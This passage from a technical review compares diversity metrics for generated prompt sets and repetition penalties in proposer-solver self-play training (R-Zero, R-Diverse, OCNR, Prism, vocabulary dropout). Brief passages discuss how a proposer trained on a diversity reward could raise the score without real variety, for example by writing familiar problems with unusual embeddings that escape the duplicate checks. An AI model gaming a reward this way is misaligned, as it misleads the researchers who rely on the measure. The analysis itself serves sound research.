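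Invalid outputs can also distort measures of diversity. When Shypula and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 by embedding distance, the base model seemed the most diverse, although very few of its programs worked. Models tuned on human preferences wrote valid programs that varied less, but they wrote so many more of them that their effective diversity was higher.

### The Vendi score and DCScore

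The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, estimates how many completely different items a set is equivalent to. It starts with a table K that contains the similarity of every pair of prompts, from 0 for unrelated prompts to 1 for identical ones. A program divides the table by N and calculates its eigenvalues λ, which show how the set's variation is divided among independent directions. They add up to one, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

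Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

Four completely different prompts have eigenvalues of ¼, ¼, ¼ and ¼, and a score of 4. Two pairs of identical prompts, with each pair completely different from the other, have eigenvalues of ½, ½, 0 and 0, and a score of 2. Three identical prompts and one completely different one have eigenvalues of ¾, ¼, 0 and 0, and a score of exp(0.562), or about 1.75. The last two sets both contain two kinds of prompt, but the uneven set scores lower. Partial similarity also lowers the score, so four prompts that all have a similarity of 0.5 to one another score 2.93.

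Calculating the eigenvalues takes time proportional to N³. If the similarities are dot products of embeddings with d numbers each, a shortcut reduces this to d²N. For 8,000 prompts and embeddings of 1,024 numbers, that is about one-sixtieth of the work.

The standard score gives little weight to rare kinds. Suppose 990 of 1,000 prompts are of one kind and ten are of another. The Vendi score is 1.06, so losing the rare kind altogether would lower it by only 0.06. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, extend the measure to a family with an adjustable order q:

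Vendi score of order q = (Σ λ^q)^(1 ÷ (1 − q))

The original score is the limit as q approaches 1. With q at 0.1, the same set scores 1.72, so the loss of the rare kind would be obvious. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend a q from 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring diversity, and an infinite q for detecting duplicates. Rare kinds of task are the first to disappear by chance, so a low q suits self-written prompts better than the original score.

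Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, start from the same table of similarities but treat diversity as a matching problem. Their measure, DCScore, calculates how strongly each prompt matches itself compared with all the prompts in the set, and adds up the results:

DCScore = Σ over i of [exp(K_ii ÷ τ) ÷ Σ over j of exp(K_ij ÷ τ)]

The number τ controls how sharply the score separates similar prompts. The table compares the measures on sets of four prompts.

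| Set of four prompts | Mean distance | Vendi score | DCScore, τ = 0.1 | DCScore, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 1.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.90 |
| Two identical pairs | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.46 |
| Three identical, one different | 0.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 1.37 |
| All identical | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a small τ, DCScore counts the kinds of prompts in a set and largely ignores how common each kind is. A set of 1,000 prompts with 991 copies of one prompt and nine unrelated prompts would get a DCScore of about 9.6 and a Vendi score of 1.07. DCScore is useful for checking whether any kinds have disappeared, while the Vendi score is better for judging whether the solver practices them in reasonable proportions. With a larger τ, even completely different prompts get a low DCScore, so scores computed with different values of τ are not comparable.

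Once the similarities have been calculated, DCScore takes time proportional to the square of the number of texts. Zhu and colleagues timed DCScore and the Vendi score on 64,000 sentences from movie reviews. With one complex similarity function, DCScore took 117 seconds and the Vendi score took 449. With simple products of embeddings, the Vendi score was faster, taking 76 seconds while DCScore took 112.

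Both scores depend on the embeddings. If an embedding model places two problems far apart because their settings differ, no later formula can reveal that they need the same calculation.

### Comparison with a reference set

NovelSum, which Yang and colleagues developed, takes into account how crowded each region of the embedding space is. They argue that in mathematics and code, prompts with similar meanings can still teach quite different things, so a small distance there should count for more. The novelty of prompt i is

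Σ over j of (1 ÷ rank of j) × density(j)^0.5 × distance(i, j)

NovelSum adds up the novelty of all the prompts in a set. A prompt's novelty depends on its distances to the other prompts, which are ranked by closeness so that the nearest have the most influence. Distances to prompts in dense regions also count for more. The density at a prompt is one divided by the total distance from it to its ten nearest neighbors in a large source collection. Computing time grows in proportion to N² log N for N prompts, and a set of 10,000 took ten seconds on one graphics processor once the embeddings were ready. The weakness is that the source collection determines which regions are dense. If it contains few requests that a model should decline, differences among such requests will count for little.

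Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, compare a set directly with a reference set. They calculate three distances:

- A is the average distance from each evaluated prompt to the nearest reference prompt.
- W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average movement that would turn the evaluated set into the reference set.
- κ is the average distance between two randomly chosen reference prompts, which sets the scale.

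The two scores are

fidelity = exp(−A ÷ κ)

diversity = exp(−(W − A) ÷ κ)

Suppose the reference is half algebra and half geometry, with a distance of 0 within each subject and 1 between them, so κ is 0.5. A set that contains only algebra has perfect fidelity because every prompt has a match in the reference. But half of the set would have to move to geometry to match the reference, so W is 0.5 and the diversity score is exp(−1), or 0.37. A set with 75% algebra and 25% geometry scores 0.61. Recall, an older measure, is the share of the reference that has any match in the evaluated set, so the 75–25 set would have perfect recall.

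This kind of diversity score measures coverage if the reference represents the task space well. But anything outside the reference counts as an error. If a third of the set were valid statistics problems, equally far from algebra and geometry, and the rest were split evenly between those two subjects, fidelity would fall to 0.51 and diversity would remain at 1. A low fidelity score for a self-play system that is supposed to move beyond its starting data could indicate either useful new tasks or useless ones.

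The style of the reference also matters. For tests on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, Wang, Manole and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a new version of each training problem and used these as the reference. Using the original problems would have mixed differences in writing style with the differences in mathematical structure that they wanted to measure. Exact values of W take a lot of computation for large sets, so they used an approximation.

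### Cells and categories

A more direct approach divides the task space into cells and counts the ones that contain a prompt:

cell coverage = occupied cells ÷ total cells

Measured coverage depends heavily on the number of cells in the grid. Ten prompts can fill every cell of a ten-cell grid, but at most 1% of a 1,000-cell grid. Friedman and Dieng list the need to choose a cell size as a weakness of this approach. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the grid and the number of prompts.

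Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instruction Sets*, evaluated Infinity Instruct Subject, a collection of about 1.5 million generated instructions. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and divided the map into a grid of 200 by 200 cells. A sample of 20,000 instructions can occupy at most half of the 40,000 cells, and would occupy about 39% if scattered uniformly at random. The map is also a heavy simplification, because two dimensions cannot preserve all the distances among embeddings.

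Counting occupied cells ignores how many prompts each one contains. A ten-cell grid counts as full even if one cell holds 991 prompts and the other nine hold one each. The entropy of the cells, −Σ p log p, where p is each cell's share of the prompts, accounts for this because it is higher when the prompts are spread more evenly. But some sets of prompts have no natural cells. Wang, Manole and colleagues found no clear clusters in the embeddings of their generated math problems, and several standard clustering methods gave no useful result.

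Named categories are easier to interpret than grid cells. In *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026) had a language model build taxonomies, trees that divide a subject into ever narrower topics. A model then assigns each item to the best-fitting category. Coverage at each level of the tree is the share of the categories at that level that contain at least one item. This method is much slower than a grid because it requires at least one model call per item, but it identifies the empty categories by name, so developers know what to add.

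Davidson and colleagues compared taxonomy coverage with embedding distance on samples of 1,000 items. Existing datasets were sometimes more diverse than data from Simula, the paper's generation system, and sometimes less diverse when measured by embedding distance. They almost always covered less of the taxonomy, particularly at its narrower levels, so the two measures can rank the same datasets in opposite orders. The taxonomy comparison favors Simula, which generates its data by working through this kind of taxonomy.

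### What an example teaches

The measures described so far don't depend on the model being trained. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares examples by their gradients. An example's gradient is the list of small changes to the model's parameters that would make the example's answer more likely. To a first approximation, training on one example helps with another in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. Training on either of two examples with similar gradients therefore has nearly the same effect, even if they are worded differently.

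The measure, G-Vendi, takes four steps:

1. A small model with 0.5 billion parameters reads each problem with its answer, and a program calculates the gradient.
2. The program scales every gradient to the same length, so that only its direction matters.
3. A random projection compresses each gradient from about half a billion numbers to 1,024 while roughly preserving the products between gradients.
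4. The program calculates the Vendi score from those products.

Most of the compute goes to one gradient calculation per example, which takes far more than counting words but much less than training a full model on each candidate set. The small model only stands in for the one developers want to train, and it needs no special preparation.

Jung and colleagues built two sets of math problems to compare G-Vendi with the Vendi score on embeddings. DiverseReason used 10,000 seed problems but only 100 personas, which are descriptions of imaginary people that influence a problem's setting. DiversePersona used 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas, so it had more varied settings but fewer kinds of reasoning. The table gives the results for samples of 10,000 problems, with performance relative to a model trained on a much larger pool of problems.

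| Set | Performance on unseen benchmarks | Vendi score on embeddings | G-Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseReason | 54.8 | 22.0 | 63.2 |
| DiversePersona | 38.2 | 24.5 | 51.9 |

The model learned less from the set with the higher embedding score. A proposer that keeps changing the characters and settings of the same few problems could also get a misleadingly high score.

G-Vendi requires an answer for every prompt. A wrong answer or strange format can also produce an unusual gradient, so the score is meaningful only for data of similar quality. Using the same small model throughout self-play would keep scores comparable between rounds, but its gradients may not reflect what an improved solver still has to learn.

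### Tests against trained models

The most useful test of a measure is whether datasets with higher scores produce better models. Jung and colleagues tested this with more than 300 training runs. They generated 1.5 million examples each for mathematics and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). They then drew subsets with different levels of diversity, trained small models on them, and tested each model on seven unfamiliar benchmarks in its subject.

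Yang and colleagues used general chat data instead. They selected 53 sets of 10,000 examples by various methods and trained Llama-3-8B on each. They then repeated the experiment with 25 sets and Qwen-2.5-7B. GPT-4 judged the results on two chat benchmarks.

The table shows how closely each measure tracked performance, where 1 is a perfect positive relationship and 0 is none. The figures from Jung and colleagues are rank correlations, and those from Yang and colleagues are averages of a rank correlation and an ordinary correlation.

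| Measure | Mathematics (Jung) | Language inference (Jung) | Chat, Llama (Yang) | Chat, Qwen (Yang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | – | – | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Entropy of two-word sequences | 0.74 | 0.66 | – | – |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Vendi score on embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Entropy of 1,000 clusters | – | – | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | – | – | 0.97 | 0.90 |
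| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 | – | – |

Yang and colleagues conclude that word-level measures are only weakly related to performance. But they calculate the type-token ratio, the share of different words in a text, on 30 words from each example and then average over the set. This measures variety within examples, so it cannot detect duplicate examples. In their experiment, a single example repeated 10,000 times scored higher than a random selection. Their finding is therefore weak evidence against self-BLEU or distinct-n, which compare examples with one another. In the mathematics test, the entropy of two-word sequences over the whole set did nearly as well as embeddings.

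NovelSum's results are impressive, but the test was easier than one might expect from 53 sets. Nearly half of them contained deliberate duplicates, some of them extreme, and any measure that detects duplicates will score better by ranking those sets low. NovelSum is also sensitive to its settings. Removing the extra weight for near neighbors reduced the Llama figure from 0.97 to 0.55, and doubling the exponent on density reduced it to 0.76.

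A measure can track performance well for one model and poorly for another. Yang and colleagues also tested facility location, which measures how close each item in the source collection is to the nearest selected example. It comes closer to measuring coverage than most of the others. Its correlation with performance was 0.77 for Llama but 0.08 for Qwen.

Jung and colleagues found that the diversity of training data matters most on unfamiliar benchmarks, where a diverse set of 10,000 examples often beat a less diverse set of 100,000. On test problems like those in the training data, diversity had a weaker effect and the number of examples mattered more. A self-play system that evaluates itself only on familiar problems could therefore lose diversity without much change in its scores.

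In a smaller test, Zhu and colleagues generated data for text classification at three settings of sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Accuracy rose with DCScore, from 89.1% to 90.4% for data generated without examples and from 70.1% to 73.4% with examples. Between the two methods, however, a higher DCScore did not mean higher accuracy. Their main test measured whether scores rise with temperature, which is too easy a test to separate good measures from poor ones. Distinct-n did almost as well on it as DCScore and the Vendi score, with correlations of at least 0.97.

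Wang, Manole and colleagues tested their diversity score on seven synthetic versions of GSM8K. The versions had similar numbers of problems, but each was based on a different share of the original training problems, from 0.1% to 10%. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each version and tested it on GSM8K. Accuracy correlated strongly with the diversity score (0.973) but had no statistically significant correlation with fidelity. With only seven versions, a standard calculation gives a plausible range of about 0.82 to 0.996 for the diversity correlation. The versions also formed a single planned series in one subject, so any measure that rises with the number of original problems would probably have correlated well with accuracy.

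Infinity Instruct provides the most direct test of coverage. Du and colleagues built sets of 20,000 instructions that differed in coverage and depth. They defined coverage as the logarithm of the number of occupied cells on their map, and depth as a combination of how many skills an instruction involves and how poorly the base model predicted the response. Llama-3-8B did better on two chat benchmarks as either coverage or depth increased, and coverage seemed to matter more at this size. Because every set had the same number of instructions, the improvement did not come from extra data. But the sets may have differed in other ways, such as instruction quality, and the result applies to one model and one map.

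All these studies trained models on fixed sets of examples with answers. None tested a proposer and solver that change together, or reinforcement learning, where a prompt's difficulty determines whether training on it has any effect. The studies support using embeddings and gradients to compare similar prompt sets, but they don't establish a score below which self-play will fail.

### Prompt sets from current models

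*Invent a Dataset* (Singh, Djurisic and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these measures to five models released in 2026: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model received descriptions of eight datasets, such as medical questions or used-car advertisements in Serbian, and had to produce up to 20,000 examples per description without any seed examples. The researchers work for Adaption, and the study compares these models with Adaption's own data generator.

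When models wrote one example per request, their output for the medical dataset had almost no diversity, with DCScores of 0.03 or less. These scores appear to be shares of the maximum, since the original DCScore cannot fall below one. Asking for as many examples as would fit in a single response gave the most varied results, probably because the model could take its earlier examples into account. R-Zero's fixed instruction resembles the one-example method, although the proposer's training and repetition penalty may counteract the loss of diversity.

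The researchers used the better method for the main comparison. They measured diversity on random samples of 2,000 prompts so that sets of different sizes would be comparable. The table shows how DCScore changed as the sets grew and what share of the prompts were exact duplicates.

| Generator | Change in DCScore, 2,000 to 20,000 examples | Exact duplicates at 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −15% | 8.4% |
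| GLM-5.3 | −8% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −7% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +0.4% | 18.8% |
| Adaption's generator | +7% | 0% |

The full sets probably contain more duplicates than this. If a prompt appears exactly twice among 20,000, a random sample of 2,000 has about a 1% chance of including both copies. DeepSeek's score stayed steady, but its prompts were the most repetitive at every size, so changes in score need to be read alongside the scores themselves. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues described earlier, however, DeepSeek-V4 produced the most varied set without seeds. The two studies used different instructions, measures and competing models, so neither ranking is likely to hold in general.

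Adaption's generator produced more diverse examples, but they were less relevant to the request. A language model scored relevance on a ten-point scale, and at 5,000 examples Adaption's generator received 7.5, compared with 8.9 for Claude Opus 5 and 8.7 for GLM-5.3. Some of the extra variety may therefore have fallen outside the intended range of tasks.

Singh and colleagues also trained models on the medical datasets and had Gemini 3.1 Pro rank their answers. Llama-3.3-70B trained on Adaption's data ranked first for 54% of the test questions, compared with 25% for the untrained version and 9% for the best version trained on another generator's data. With Qwen3.5-9B, the untrained model ranked first more often than any trained version. Adaption chose the tasks, test questions and methods, and it compared a complete product with simple requests to general models. The evidence for its product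 is therefore weaker than the evidence that all five general models produced many duplicates without seeds.

### Measures as rewards

A diversity score is most informative when the system has not been trained to raise it. Once the score becomes a reward, training favors any change that increases it, including changes that do not make the tasks more varied. For example, after training with R-Zero's repetition penalty, a low self-BLEU score would mainly confirm that the penalty had worked.

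Choosing data by a measure has similar effects even without reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues found that each measure gives higher scores to datasets chosen by its own criterion. One selection method accepted an example only if it was far enough from those already chosen. Its selection had a higher Vendi score than a random one, but the Llama model trained on it did worse, at 1.05 compared with 1.20 for random selection. With Qwen, the same method beat random selection, so the Vendi score alone did not predict which selection would produce the better model.

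Optimizing a measure can still help. When Yang and colleagues selected examples to maximize NovelSum, Llama's combined score rose to 1.55, versus 1.32 for the best existing method. Jung and colleagues used gradients to identify kinds of problems that were scarce in a dataset and kept only new problems of those kinds, which improved results on unseen benchmarks. Both teams judged success by the trained model's performance, which the selection process did not use. A self-play system similarly needs to separate the measure it optimizes from the one used to check it, for example by pairing a word-based reward with a gradient-based check, and it needs benchmarks that neither measure influences.

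### What the task space leaves out

Even an independent measure can detect gaps only in the part of the task space that its designers have described. When Davidson and colleagues compared model-written taxonomies with expert-made ones, the model's versions included about three-quarters of the experts' categories. A prompt set could fill every category in such a taxonomy, and so score 100%, while missing about a quarter of the categories the experts considered important. These would not show up as empty cells because the taxonomy doesn't include them.

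Categories drawn from existing data can have the same fault. Du and colleagues had a model label the skills and knowledge in about 7 million instructions, then removed labels that appeared fewer than 100 times as probable noise. This left 21,378 labels and made the system more reliable, but any rare skill among the deleted labels no longer counted toward coverage.

Reference sets and source collections have this limit too. A list of mathematical topics, for example, has no category for questions that omit a necessary fact. A prompt set could cover every topic on the list and still give the model no practice at asking for missing information.

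## Repetition across training rounds and penalties that remember past prompts

A proposer can also lose coverage by repeating problems from earlier rounds, even if each batch looks varied on its own. R-Zero's repetition penalty covers only the current batch, so the proposer is not penalized for writing slightly altered versions of the previous round's problems. Several research groups have linked this recycling to a decline in the solver's scores. Their main remedy is to store past questions and reduce the proposer's reward when a new question resembles them.

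### How R-Zero declines

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, ran R-Zero for five rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters. Its average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, which range from grade-school to olympiad problems, rose from 42.6 before training to 49.1 after three rounds. By round five it had fallen to 42.9, close to where it started. A model with 8 billion parameters lost much less. Its average rose from 49.2 to 54.7 and was still 53.1 after round five.

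In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained for longer. The 4-billion-parameter model again peaked at 49.1 in round three but had dropped to 34.6 by round ten, below the untrained model's 46.2.

The decline does not always appear. In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same two sizes for five rounds. Both finished above their starting scores, though the larger gained only half a point. Their version of R-Zero rewards the solver for matching the proposer's stated answer instead of the majority answer, and they used a different set of benchmarks.

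Li, He and colleagues checked each new question for repetition. A program found the three most similar questions from earlier rounds, and GPT-4o judged whether the new one duplicated any of them. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. Over the same period, the repetition penalty that R-Zero uses in training fell, so by that measure the questions seemed to become more varied. In one recurring pattern, the task is to find the smallest number n such that n is divisible by 3, n + 1 by 4 and n + 2 by 5. Other questions replace 3, 4 and 5 with 5, 7 and 11, or with 3, 5 and 7, but are solved the same way.

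The 84% figure depends on a broad definition of a duplicate. GPT-4o was instructed to count two problems as duplicates if they needed the same core method, such as the quadratic formula, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. Part of the rise may come from the growing number of old questions. Suppose a proposer never changes and chooses evenly among 5,000 kinds of question, and the program stores 2,000 questions per round. About 33% of the questions in round two would match a kind already stored, and about 80% would in round five. The R-Diverse system, which Li, He and colleagues built to prevent repetition, also accumulated old questions, yet its share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%. This contrast is better evidence of recycling than the rise within R-Zero.

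The questions within each R-Zero batch also became more alike from round to round. Li, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol group samples of 200 training questions by the structure of the task. The five largest groups held 17% of the questions in round one and 69% in round five. R-Zero's word-based clustering largely did not capture this change, and it split the largest group in round five among 22 clusters. R-Zero penalizes each question by its cluster's share of the batch. If one kind of question fills 40% of a batch, each question of that kind should lose 0.40, but splitting them evenly among 22 clusters reduces the penalty to about 0.02.

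The batch-only penalty is still in use. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to self-play on open-ended requests, but reports only two rounds, too few to show whether a similar decline would follow.

### A memory of past questions

R-Diverse keeps R-Zero's loop and adds a memory. After each round, it stores the questions that passed a difficulty filter, meaning that between 30% and 80% of the solver's answers agreed with the most common one. It also stores the majority answer and an embedding for each. While the proposer trains, a program compares the embedding x of each new question with every stored embedding e and calculates two values:

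S_max = largest cosine similarity between x and any e

S_mean = average cosine similarity between x and all e

The maximum detects a close copy of one old question. The mean detects a question that resembles much of the memory without copying any single item. Each value counts only above a threshold:

memory penalty = ½ × max(0, S_max − 0.5) + ½ × max(0, S_mean − 0.25)

The proposer's full reward is

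reward = min(p, 1 − p) − cluster size ÷ batch size − memory penalty

The first term depends on the solver's agreement p and has the same shape as R-Zero's uncertainty term, but its maximum value is 0.5 instead of 1. The second is R-Zero's within-batch repetition penalty with a different similarity measure.

The memory penalty discourages repetition but does not rule it out. Suppose a new question has a similarity of 0.9 to one stored question and an average similarity of 0.35 to the whole memory. Its memory penalty is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.25, which is half of the largest possible first term. An exact copy of an old question also loses 0.25 if its average similarity is below the threshold. If half of the solver's answers agree on it, the copy keeps a reward of 0.25 before the batch penalty, more than the 0.20 that a completely new question with 80% agreement gets.

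The solver, by contrast, repeats old questions on purpose. In each round, stored questions with their majority answers make up 30% of its training set, a practice called replay. Li, He and colleagues added replay because the solver could forget earlier kinds of problem as the proposer keeps moving to new ones. The concern is therefore that recycled questions take the place of new ones, not that repetition is harmful in itself.

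### Comparing problems by their solutions

A memory is only useful if the program can recognize an old problem in a new form. Take a farm with chickens and rabbits that have 35 heads and 94 legs between them. If x is the number of chickens and y the number of rabbits, then

x + y = 35

2x + 4y = 94

The farm has 23 chickens and 12 rabbits. A parking lot with a total of 35 motorcycles and cars and 94 wheels gives the same equations, with motorcycles in place of chickens and cars in place of rabbits. Like the earlier train and tap problems, the two problems share few words but require the same method.

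R-Diverse handles this by comparing solution programs. The coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B turns each question into a short Python function that would solve it. Its instructions are to use neutral variable names such as x and y, and to put all the numbers from the question in a list of inputs at the top. This removes the story and separates the method from the numbers. A second model then converts the program into an embedding. The chicken and car problems should produce nearly identical programs and embeddings. R-Diverse uses these embeddings for both the memory penalty and the clusters within a batch.

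The method works best for problems that have a natural solution program, and Li, He and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit other tasks. It can also produce the same program for prompts that call for different behavior. If a question is flawed or ambiguous, the code model is instructed to guess the intended problem and write a program for that, so a question that omits a necessary fact could get the same program as the complete version.

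### R-Diverse's results

With the memory and program comparison, the 4-billion-parameter model improved in every round and reached 52.6 after round five, almost ten points above R-Zero's score at that stage. The 8-billion-parameter model also improved in every round and reached 56.5. The questions also stayed suitably difficult. Li, He and colleagues took 200 questions from each round and obtained reference answers from GPT-4o. The solver that each round's proposer trained against answered between 47% and 51% of them correctly.

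They then removed parts of the system and repeated the training with the smaller model.

| Version | Mathematics average |
|---|---|
| Full R-Diverse | 52.6 |
| No replay | 51.2 |
| Memory penalty without the maximum | 50.6 |
| Memory penalty without the mean | 50.6 |
| No program comparison | 50.5 |
| Replay but no memory penalty | 49.9 |
| No memory penalty or replay | 49.6 |

Removing the memory had the largest effect. With replay, each half of the penalty added about 0.7 points on its own, while the two together added 2.7. That would suggest they work much better in combination, but the differences are small and the results have no error ranges.

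Some of the benchmarks also fluctuate a lot. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the smaller model scored 11.7, 2.2, 6.3, 16.0 and 11.0 in successive rounds. The 2024 and 2025 editions have only 30 problems each, yet together they account for more than half of the increase in the average between rounds three and five. The evidence that R-Diverse avoided R-Zero's large drop is therefore stronger than the evidence that it was still improving in the last two rounds.

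The evidence on repetition has a different weakness, because Li, He and colleagues measured it partly with the similarity that they trained the proposer to reduce. Three of their five measures use the same program embeddings as the penalties. The proposer could improve all three by writing questions whose programs have unusual embeddings, even if the questions require familiar reasoning. GPT-4o offers a more independent check, but it was given only the three old questions with the most similar embeddings. If the proposer had learned to write duplicates with embeddings far from those of the originals, GPT-4o would probably not have been given the originals.

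The remaining measure, the entropy of the proposer's next-word probabilities, does not depend on program embeddings. It rose from 0.64 to 0.94 during training, so the proposer's wording became less predictable, but its problems did not necessarily become more varied. The benchmark scores are the best independent evidence, but we can't tell from them whether the improvement came from less repetition.

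Another group, Li, Huang and colleagues, found a smaller advantage in a rerun. The group, which includes R-Zero's first author, trained several systems for five rounds and reported the best round for each.

| System | Qwen3-4B-Base | OctoThinker-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 46.2 | 24.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 28.3 |
| OCNR | 49.6 | 28.1 |
| R-Diverse | 49.8 | 28.6 |
| R-Quest | 51.6 | 30.7 |

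In Li, Huang and colleagues' rerun on the 4-billion-parameter model, R-Diverse's best round was only 0.7 points above R-Zero's, compared with 3.5 points in the original paper. R-Quest, which scored highest, is their own system, so they had more reason to tune it than its competitors. Reporting the best round also hides any later decline, which R-Diverse was meant to prevent. The rerun casts doubt on the size of R-Diverse's gain but does not test whether R-Diverse keeps training stable.

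### Other ways to discourage recycling

*OCNR* (Lee, Nam and colleagues, 2026) replaces the comparison of solution programs with a detector of familiar problems. The detector is a one-class model, which learns from examples of a single category, here problems that the solver has already trained on, and then estimates whether a new problem belongs to that category. Its input is the solver's internal representations, the numbers that the solver computes as it processes a problem. The proposer receives a lower reward when a new question is too close to the familiar ones.

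This design needs no separate code model and defines novelty using the solver's own representations. If the solver represents the chicken and car problems similarly, the detector can recognize them as one kind. But if the solver hasn't learned that they share a method, the detector may treat them as different kinds. Lee, Nam and colleagues report that the detector let models keep improving for many more rounds on mathematics and code. In the rerun by Li, Huang and colleagues, OCNR's best round was 0.5 points above R-Zero's on one model and 0.1 points below it on the other. Those differences are too small to show that OCNR reaches higher peak performance.

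Another approach remembers regions of the task space instead of individual questions. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, divided about 12,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, into 128 clusters by their embeddings. His system, Prism, assigns each new question to the nearest cluster and keeps a running count of visits. If n is the count for the question's cluster and m is the average count for all clusters, the proposer's reward is

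reward = difficulty score × (1 + 5 × exp(−n ÷ m))

A question's difficulty score is multiplied by 6 if its cluster is unvisited, by 2.84 if the cluster has an average visit count, and by 1.25 if it has three times the average. A question that is far too easy or too hard has a difficulty score of zero, so it gets no reward however rare its cluster is. The counts carry over between rounds, but the weight of each visit gradually falls, reaching half after about 69 batches. The proposer can therefore increase its reward by returning to a topic it has neglected for a while.

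Prism comes closer to rewarding coverage than R-Diverse does, because its clusters form a fixed map with identifiable gaps, though the map can only show gaps among the kinds of problem in MATH. Mishra reports that Prism scored 4.0 points higher than R-Zero on one benchmark of competition problems and 3.7 points higher on a benchmark of scientific problems. Prism also starts each round's proposer from the latest solver instead of the previous proposer, so the visit counts may not account for all of the gains.

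### Masking words at random

Vocabulary dropout, which Dineen and colleagues developed, randomly restricts the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the proposer can use. Before each batch, a program makes a new random selection in which each token stays available with a probability of 0.75 or 0.85, depending on the setting. It sets the probability of generating any other token to zero, but always keeps the few tokens that the answer format requires. The program does this both while the proposer trains and when the proposer writes questions for the solver. The method has no memory of earlier batches and doesn't compare questions with each other.

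The method makes it hard for the proposer to reuse a fixed template. Suppose a repeated phrase needs ten different tokens. If each remains available with a probability of 0.75, the chance that all ten are available is 0.75^10, or about 6%. At 0.85, the chance is about 20%. The proposer can use other tokens when some are missing, but no single substitute will always work because the missing tokens keep changing.

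Dineen and colleagues trained each version three times for five rounds and reported the average score from the final round on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Version | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| No masking | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| About 15% of tokens masked | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| About 25% of tokens masked | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The stronger mask helped the larger model by 4.4 points and hurt the smaller one by 1.8. Dineen and colleagues suggest that a larger model knows more ways to express the same idea, so it can work around missing words without writing worse questions. Two existing methods that limit the loss of randomness during training raised the larger model's average to about 41.5 but barely changed its questions' length and other simple features. Some of the mask's benefit may therefore come from preserving randomness in general.

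With the stronger mask, the questions became more varied by every measure in the study. The Vendi score, computed on embeddings, was about 15 higher than without masking, and the share of questions that were far from anything in earlier rounds was 1.5 to 2 times as large. These results are more informative than R-Diverse's because vocabulary dropout doesn't train the proposer to improve any diversity score. However, masking forces changes of wording, which can make questions look more varied in embeddings even when their substance is the same.

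The extra variety came with lower accuracy. GPT-4.1-mini checked the proposer's stated answers by solving the questions independently. By round five, the larger proposer's answers were correct for 38% of its questions without masking and 32% with the stronger mask. But without masking, most of its questions had become too easy, and only 6.4% were of suitable difficulty for training, compared with 17.6% with the mask. The masked version therefore gave the solver about twice as many correct, suitable questions in that round (325 compared with 163), which could explain part of the improvement in the solver's scores.

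### When self-play adds variety

Training a proposer does not always narrow its questions. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) compared problems written one at a time during self-play with a set written beforehand. During self-play, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote arithmetic problems while both the proposer and the solver were trained, and the proposer earned a reward when the solver's answers were neither all the same nor all different. To create the earlier set, the researchers asked the model for 16 problems per response, ranging from easy to hard, and repeated the request 400 times to get 6,400 problems.

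The problems from self-play were more varied, and the solver learned more from them. The proposer began with expressions such as 563 + 247 − 189, and by step 20 it was writing 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model has trouble following an abstract request for variety or difficulty, and that the solver's results give the proposer a more concrete signal.

The comparison changed several things at once, including the instructions, the number of problems per response and whether the proposer was training. Another of their experiments suggests that training the proposer contributed little. Accuracy on three-digit multiplication was 94.8% when they updated the proposer every five steps and 93.4% when they never updated it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. They also judged variety from a plot that reduced the problems to a few dimensions, and the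 task covered only simple arithmetic.

Singh and colleagues found that writing many examples in one response gives more variety than writing them one by one, which seems to conflict with this result, but their model stayed fixed, while in self-play the model changes between problems. Chen and colleagues reported the best accuracy over 100 training steps, so their results would not show a later decline like R-Zero's. Their experiment shows that self-play can widen a narrow starting set, but not whether the variety would last.

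### Wrong answers or repeated questions

The falling accuracy of majority answers is another possible cause of R-Zero's decline. If most attempts make the same mistake, training rewards that mistake and makes it more likely to win the next vote. Chen and colleagues warn of this risk. In one of their examples, the solver rounds 384 ÷ 104 down to 3 and answers 235, when the correct answer is about 235.7. A solver that consistently made this error would receive full reward.

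In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) showed that unreliable rewards alone can ruin self-play. Their model wrote small programs and predicted each one's output. They varied whether a filter rejected programs that failed or gave inconsistent outputs, and whether the solver's reward depended on the true output or on agreement among its own answers.

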